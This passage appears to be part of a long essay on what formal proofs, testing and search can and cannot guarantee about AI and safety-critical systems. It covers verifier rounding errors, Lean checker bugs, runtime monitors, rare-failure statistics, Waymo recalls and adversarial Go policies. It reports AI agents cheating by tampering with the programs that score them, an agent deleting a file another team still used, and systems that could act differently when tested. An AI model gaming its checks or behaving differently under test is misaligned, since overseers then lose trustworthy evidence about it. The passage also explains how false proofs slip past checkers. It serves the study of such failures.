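In the distributed systems, developers had mostly misdescribed the program's surroundings, but when proofs about neural networks fail, the error is often in the model of the AI itself. Most verifiers prove that an image classifier gives the same label to all images within a set distance of a given one, but they assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217.

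In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this gap to refute a verifier's results. They took an image that had been certified as robust and dimmed it until it barely passed verification. They then used the verifier to find a nearby image that almost changed the label, and made tiny random changes to its pixels to try to flip the label. They tested 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image whose label changed even though the verifier had ruled this out.

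Each of the five implementations failed at least once. The worst, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of 64 cases. Jia and Rinard chose borderline images, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, later found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for networks as they are run in practice.

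*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a more cautious verifier, which might be expected to absorb such small errors. The verifier uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the winning label's lead over each other label could shrink within the permitted distance, and it approves an image only if every lead is larger than its bound. The verifier is itself formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false approvals only for distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter. At the standard distances, a search found none among the test images.

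Murray then altered a network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic these changes cancel almost completely, so the verifier's results stayed the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the changes made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of these. In a similar attack on a network that classifies small colour photographs, 370 approvals, or 7.9% of the total, were false.

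To remedy this failure, Murray proved a limit on the rounding error and required the winning label's lead to exceed that limit as well. The new verifier rejects every image for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it approves almost as many images as before on most of the networks.

Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Proofs about programs usually assume that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them. But in many memory chips, reading one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which is called Rowhammer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They suggest extending the proofs to cover processors and sensors, which would replace assumptions about memory with assumptions about materials and manufacturing.

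### Biology, people and initial conditions

Engineers can fix a missing limit on rounding errors because the rules of computer arithmetic are public and exact. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that a similar fix is possible for living things. One critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers, and that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on direct threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and why.

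The verifier can avoid the problem of the network's size by checking each output instead of the parameters, as the braking robot's safety filter does.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should prove that whatever they make is safe for people. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds describes the proposal as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that fully predicting a virus's effects on a person would require simulating the virus and the human body for years, starting from measurements of the body that nobody can make. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone would require a similar model of the minds of the reader and everyone the reader might forward the answer to.

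Proponents reply that a world model can include uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without saying which are likely, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works well for the braking robot, because the proof requires a limit on how fast people walk but no model of how they decide where to walk. Suppose a person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s. On a dry floor the robot takes 0.6 s to stop and covers 0.7 m, while the person covers at most 0.9 m. If the robot starts braking when the person is slightly more than 1.6 m away, it will stop before they can meet.

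The same method can handle uncertain initial conditions. If the robot's speed may be anything up to 2.1 m/s instead of exactly 2 m/s, its stopping distance on a dry floor is at most about 0.76 m, still less than 0.8 m. At 2.2 m/s it would be about 0.83 m, and the guarantee would fail. Small measurement errors are tolerable here because their effect stays small, but they are a much bigger problem in systems where small differences grow quickly. Proponents answer that engineers can design new systems whose behaviour is easy to bound, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones.

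But a set of possibilities must include the truth and still be narrow enough to let the system do something useful. If the floor might allow braking at only 0.1 m/s², the robot must allow 20.2 m to stop, and it could hardly move in many warehouses. Modelling uncertainty answers the objection for physical motion but not for persuasion, because walking speed has a physical limit and nobody knows a comparable limit on how a person may react to a message. If the model allows every reaction, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to block nearly all of them.

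Another reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, proving that the machine cannot make them requires no simulation of the human body. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list, so safety would depend on how complete the specification is. The same paper also proposes keeping the risk of harmful applications below a limit for any given sequence. That broader goal requires knowing how molecular structure relates to disease, so the critics' objection still applies.

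Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that testing provides a guarantee without assumptions, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, who wants a mixture of methods and objects to exaggerated claims for one of them. A test on the real floor can also reveal a hazard that no engineer thought to put in the model.

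Explicit assumptions have practical value, since anyone who reads "the floor allows braking at 4 m/s² or more" can measure the floor. But Fonseca and colleagues show how much can stay implicit even in a formal proof. Verdi's developers had assumed that requests arrive whole, and the proof did not reveal that this was false. Verification still greatly narrowed the search for bugs, because they lay at the edges of the verified code.

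### Checking the model while the system runs

A runtime monitor can check whether the real machine still behaves like the one in the proof. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from the verified model. It produces a formula relating each set of measurements to the next, and a proof that measurements satisfying the formula are consistent with the model. As long as the measurements are accurate and every check passes, the safety theorem applies to the run so far.

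ModelPlex distinguishes three checks. One compares the observed motion with the model's equations, and another compares the controller's command with the commands the verified controller could have chosen. The third tests whether the command would stay safe until the next check if reality departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

With perfect sensors, the check on motion would detect the braking robot's wet floor as soon as the brakes act, but measurement error delays detection. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, the measured fall in speed may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, so the monitor must allow a shortfall of that size to avoid false alarms. After t seconds of braking on the wet floor, the speed has fallen by 2t m/s instead of the 4t m/s that the model requires. The true shortfall is 2t m/s, but the measured shortfall may be as small as 2t − 0.1 m/s. An alarm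 is therefore certain only after 0.1 s, during which the robot travels another 0.19 m. A brake test at the start of the run would have to last longer than 0.1 s.

A later set of tools, VeriPhy, extends the proof from the model to the monitor's machine code. This leaves less unverified connecting code, the kind in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, but the proof still does not cover the software that reads the sensors and drives the motors. A monitor also cannot react to anything the sensors miss, such as a glass door. If the specification is wrong, the system can pass every check and still do harm.

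### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs used to take so much work that few developers attempted them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. By February 2026 this had hardly begun. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) pointed out that AI agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks but could not yet prove it correct. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs.

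Proof-writing has since advanced quickly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent, given one whole lemma at a time, got better results than systems built specially for proof. Anthropic has announced a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI-written proofs have also held up in testing. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes having another AI agent attack lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assume is correct. It also found that a 156-byte archive with a false size in its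 header could crash the program through unverified code. Nine years earlier, Fonseca and colleagues had also found bugs outside the verified code in systems whose proofs were written by people.

A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy lean-zip's theorem, so the theorem alone does not establish that the files get any smaller. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) stresses that a proof checker cannot catch a mistaken specification, and recommends testing specifications as well as programs. Fonseca and colleagues had already tested specifications by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether it still passed verification.

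AI is less reliable at writing specifications than at writing proofs. *LiveFMBench* (2026) found that AI systems failed to write correct specifications even under favourable conditions, often because of subtle mistakes such as an incomplete condition on the inputs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real software problems with known solutions. An agent that had to write its own specification did no better than an agent without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed the paper's audit. Gaps in a specification matter more when a capable AI searches for outputs that pass the check, because the search may favour outputs with flaws that the specification doesn't rule out.

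Researchers disagree about how far the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. *Harnessing Code Agents* still attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of producing proofs, whereas *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) attributes it to the effort of producing specifications. Murray's work on rounding errors suggests how people and AI may divide the work in future. AI helped develop the ideas and the formal proofs, while Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems.

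This division of labour relies on a trustworthy checker, and AI has become good at finding flaws in checkers. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced that it had fixed a bug that could make its kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accept any statement. A researcher had found the bug with the help of an AI model. Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for another such bug, which an attacker could exploit even when users followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs. A separately written checker did not have that bug, but the bug's discoverer showed that a single false proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in the second checker, so using several checkers makes deception harder but does not rule it out.

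A false proof can also get past a sound kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean. For the same input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string and its compiled code gave a non-empty one. Together they implied that the two strings were equal, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. A careful reader could have spotted the problem, because Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one about the compiler.

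This evidence concerns programs and mathematics, not how well AI can model a warehouse floor, a virus or a crowd. An AI could prove the stopping theorem for any braking rate an engineer supplies, and it could suggest conditions the engineer had overlooked, such as a leaking freezer. But someone would still have to test the robot on ice to learn how hard it can brake there.

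## What failure-free testing and operation can show

Testing the braking robot can give a probabilistic guarantee without a model of the AI or the world, if the recorded runs are a fair sample of future runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot completes n runs without a collision. If it collides with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

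(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. A different confidence level changes only the numerator, which is 0.7 for 50% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. At 95% confidence, the numerator rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

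The 95% describes the method rather than this particular robot. Whatever the true collision rate is, at most 5% of test series will produce a bound below it.

The bound is correct for the braking robot, because its true failure rate is 0.01%. But there is a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) that 3,000 runs would never include a wet floor. The testers would then have seen no failures and have a valid bound, but they would not know that the robot crashes on every wet floor.

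A robot that fails in 0.01% of runs is ten times safer than a target of 0.1%, yet it would fail a 3,000-run test that allows no failures about one time in four. To show that its rate is 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the robot has only a 5% chance of completing that many. A test that allows no failures is therefore practical only for systems that are much safer than the target requires.

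### Runs that resemble one another too much

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose floors are wet for a whole day at a time, on one day in 100, so the long-run collision rate is 1%. Fifty robots make 5,000 runs on their first day, when the floor is probably dry. If it is, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.06%, about one seventeenth of the true rate, because the runs all share one day's floor conditions and so are not independent.

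Even with independent trials, the bound covers only the average over all conditions. If a condition occurs in a fraction f of trials, n failure-free trials include about nf under that condition, so the bound for it is roughly 3/(nf). For wet floors and 3,000 runs, nf is 0.3 and the formula gives 10, which is no bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Conformal prediction, which turns errors on past data into limits on future errors, similarly assumes that future data will resemble past data.

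### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

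Testing for less severe outcomes takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a comparable injury rate. More severe failures are generally rarer, so a given mileage provides less evidence about them.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because they would cause fewer deaths per mile.

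Small improvements are also hard to demonstrate. If driverless cars really killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers, the same statistical method would require about 5 billion miles of driving, with about 43 deaths, to show that they were safer at all. Showing a large improvement would take far less driving.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. Developers would need other kinds of evidence, and regulators would need rules that could change as experience accumulated.

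### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft control systems have to meet much stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

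Developers usually fix each bug as it appears during testing, so the program improves. Reliability growth models extrapolate from this trend to try to predict the failure rate of the latest version without testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes.

A program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input to meet the aircraft requirement. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would reach that probability after removing 23 bugs. But rarer bugs take longer to appear, and the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last bug they needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

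Redundancy reduces the testing needed to show a very low failure rate only if the programs can be assumed to fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in 10 billion. Testers could measure the individual rates in an afternoon on a fast machine. But programmers may find the same cases difficult and make similar mistakes, and Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates. Showing directly that the two programs fail together no more than once in 10 billion inputs would take about 30 billion trials without a joint failure.

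Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using data. If an observer starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another and sees the system run for T hours without a failure, the observer should give it a probability of T/(T + t) of surviving another t hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will last the next 1,000 hours, the observer needs a failure-free record of 99,000 hours. To put the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight at one in a billion, the observer needs a record of about 10 billion hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli obtained.

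Confidence in such systems therefore has to come mostly from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini examined such sources, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and found none that could support a claim this strong.

### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing starts. They may have proved part of the code correct, or have a good record with earlier versions. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one in detail, and the details can greatly affect what they conclude from a failure-free record.

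Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. It grew out of work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. In a simple version, the engineers state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior distribution fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

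Suppose the engineers want to claim that the failure rate is at most b, which is higher than ε. In the worst case, all the favourable belief sits exactly at ε, the acceptable rate that makes a clean record least likely. The rest sits just above b, where a rate violates the claim but is otherwise as compatible as possible with a clean record. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore at least

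θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the braking robot, let b be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 100,000. If the engineers start out 90% confident that the robot meets the stricter goal, they need 755 clean runs to be 95% confident of the weaker claim, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. If they start at 50%, they need about 2,970, so the prior evidence saves almost no testing, and at 10% they need about 5,190. If they start at 95%, they need no tests, because the prior already supports the claim.

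*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Robu and colleagues, applies a variant of the method to driverless cars. With the simple formula above, 90% prior confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would reduce the 275 million miles to about 76 million. That reduction is useful, but aircraft requirements would still be impractical to test. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the target would still leave about 95,000 years of failure-free testing.

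Failure-free tests can't raise the guaranteed confidence in the goal itself. In that case b equals ε, the two powers in the formula cancel, and the confidence stays at θ however many clean runs the engineers collect. Here the engineers would be wrong about the goal, since the robot's true collision rate is 1 in 10,000. They could easily have arrived at their 90% by checking the braking formula for dry floors and never thinking of wet ones. The method guards against an over-optimistic choice of distribution, but it assumes that θ is correct.

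### The record of driverless cars

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project is now the company Waymo, which says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock had called impossible to reach by testing before release, but Waymo accumulated its miles by carrying paying passengers.

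Waymo compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences it published. The last row uses the national death rate from Kalra and Paddock instead.

| Outcome | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
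| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Death | 3 | Included in the row above | Not settled |

There is no longer serious doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on average than human drivers. Waymo raised the human figure for all injuries because many minor crashes are never reported to police, but even without that correction its cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes. For serious injuries, three observed crashes give an upper bound of 7.8, far below the 58 expected from human drivers. The results have also been stable. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. With almost five times the mileage, the figures are now 93% and 96%.

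The average across cities doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in each one. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Its cars also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound there is about 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

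The data do not yet settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. A single death would raise the distance needed to show parity from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate covers motorcycles, trucks and rural highways. Given how much Waymo has reduced serious injuries, a death rate above the human one would be surprising, but that is an inference from milder crashes, not from a count of deaths.

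Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet had added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, it could show parity on deaths in about a year if very few occur, but it would need about 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

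The case closely resembles the robot's wet floor. More than 220 million miles of driving had bounded the average injury rate, but very few of those miles can have been on flooded roads with higher speed limits. If such roads made up one mile in 100 million, the record would include only about two miles on them, too few to bound the injury rate there. The event still doesn't appear in the injury counts, because nobody was hurt.

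Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars because they shared the same flaw in handling floods. A large fleet collects miles quickly, but its cars run much the same software, so it doesn't spread risk as many different drivers would. As a first remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. This required knowing where and when floods were likely, which is a small piece of a world model, but not how often the cars would fail in them.

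Another recall shows why failures in a fleet may not be independent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five Waymo cars that drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April. On one day in May, seven entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A single construction site can cause the same failure in every car that passes it, just as a wet day can affect every robot in the warehouse.

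By 29 June, Waymo had installed new software on all the affected cars. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere. Miles driven before the June update could not show whether the update worked. Strictly, earlier miles don't count towards a new version's record unless there is reason to believe that the change made nothing worse. The crash comparison could not have given a warning either, because its human benchmarks exclude freeways.

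### Measured rates for AI agents

Developers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, can run many more trials than a car company, but it is harder to say which tasks are representative.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

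Differences as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% are not due to chance, but smaller ones may be, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. One model's rate is also a poor guide to the rate of another model from the same developer, as the two Google models show.

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. It could also mean that the agent cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have a very different experience from the others. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and five clean runs are weak evidence about any single variant. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, because its approximation is poor when n is so small.)

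The rate doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does, either. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Restoring a backup could undo that, but a catastrophic failure is by definition irreparable. To show that an agent causes such a failure less than once in a million tasks, testers would need 3 million runs without one, on tasks like those the agent will face in use. Adversarial and accelerated testing try to reduce that number by making failures more frequent.

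All these calculations are invalid if a system can tell tests from real use, because its behaviour in tests is then no longer a sample of its behaviour in use.

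## Searching for rare failures instead of waiting for them

A tester who suspects that wet floors are dangerous can wet the floor and see the braking robot crash on the first run, instead of needing thousands of runs to find out. Search methods automate this kind of test for hazards that nobody has identified in advance. Most treat the AI as a black box, but they have to control its surroundings, so they usually run in a simulator. The simulator serves as the world model, even if nobody can understand how it works.

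### The likeliest path to a failure

In adaptive stress testing, a program learns to make a simulated system fail by choosing disturbances at each time step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next move. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any controller to react.

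The program improves by reinforcement learning, with a reward made up of three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to how far the system was from failing at its closest

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the best possible total belongs to the likeliest failure.

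Suppose the braking robot can fail on a wet floor, with probability 1 in 10,000, or on a dry floor with late sensor readings, with probability 1 in a million. The logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −13.8, so the program gets a higher reward for finding the wet-floor failure. The robot stops 10 cm short of the obstacle on a dry floor, but only 3 cm short on a damp floor that allows braking at 3.5 m/s². The penalty is therefore smaller on the damp floor, which steers the search towards slippery floors before it has found a crash.

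Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled software and could not see its internal state. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18, whereas random simulation found none in the computing time they allowed. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some happened because conflicting messages between the aircraft led ACAS X to give all three the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

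The search picked the worst manoeuvres it could find, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000 across almost six million simulated encounters.

The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe. Lee and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing, a near-collision may be impossible or the search may have missed one. The value of an empty result depends on how often the search finds failures that exist. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an encounter can end in a near-collision. If the search finds 90% of possible near-collisions, an empty result lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance is still 47%. Engineers could plant known faults to measure the detection rate, but real faults may be harder to find.

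A search can find failures and still miss the most likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the tree search that Lee and colleagues used. How likely a failure appears also depends on the model of the surroundings. Lee and colleagues used an existing model of how aircraft fly, based on radar data, but their simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic. They concluded that sudden dives and climbs towards another aircraft were even rarer than the model predicted.

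### Turning failures into a rate

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from tests that make failures common on purpose. Testers draw the conditions from an artificial distribution q instead of the real distribution p, then correct for the difference with weights:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the condition in test i, and cᵢ is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is small for conditions more common in the tests than in real use.

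Suppose testers toss a coin before each of 1,000 runs to decide whether to wet the floor. Each wet run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 500 runs are wet and all of them end in a crash, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is the robot's true collision rate. The number of wet runs will typically differ from 500 by about 16, which changes the estimate by about 3%. Ordinary testing would need about 10 million runs to be as precise.

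The saving depends on knowing how often floors are wet in real use. The tests show that the robot crashes on wet floors, but someone has to supply the figure that 1 run in 10,000 is on a wet floor. If daytime mopping raises that to 1 run in 20, the same tests with the old weights give a crash rate 500 times too low.

The tests must also cover every condition that can cause a failure. Suppose a leaking freezer covers the floor with ice in 1 run out of 1,000, causing a crash each time. If the testers never use ice, their estimate stays near 0.0001, although the true rate is now 0.0011. Using ice too rarely also gives poor estimates. If ice appears in 1 test out of 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 tests will not include it. If it does appear, that one crash has a weight of 100 and adds 0.1 to the estimate, 100 times the correct amount.

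### How far random testing lags behind

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random and guided testing on two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent. One kind drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell. The first two rows of the table give medians over five agents of each kind.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
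|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes. If its developers had tested it at random for as many episodes, they would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no failure. A typical test is much shorter and would probably have suggested that the agent never falls.

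A search for failures is hard to guide because a good agent provides almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the agent's training, when it failed more often, to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to choose the test distribution for importance sampling. Only the relative risks matter, so the predictions can all be ten times too high without doing any harm.

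Guidance cut the number of episodes needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,000, but cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The second saving was smaller because a rate estimate has to cover all the ways of failing, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. The last two rows of the table give the number of episodes needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against the true rate because they had also run 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. That check isn't possible for a system whose failures are too rare or too damaging to observe.

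The method assumes that early versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures, which can be wrong. For example, a simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but it found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starting conditions and still fell from others.

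### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a useful test case because its rules determine exactly what every move does. They provide a perfect world model, so only a model of the AI is missing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to its weights.

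Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so they trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman level, and 72% when it searched 10 million. This adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. A human expert learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

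KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from such ring positions. The old adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained version, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the same network, even with a larger search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

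| Defended program | Win rate of a newly trained adversary | Positions the program searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% with a new trick | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% with a ring | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% with a ring | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% with a ring | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% with a ring | 65,536 |

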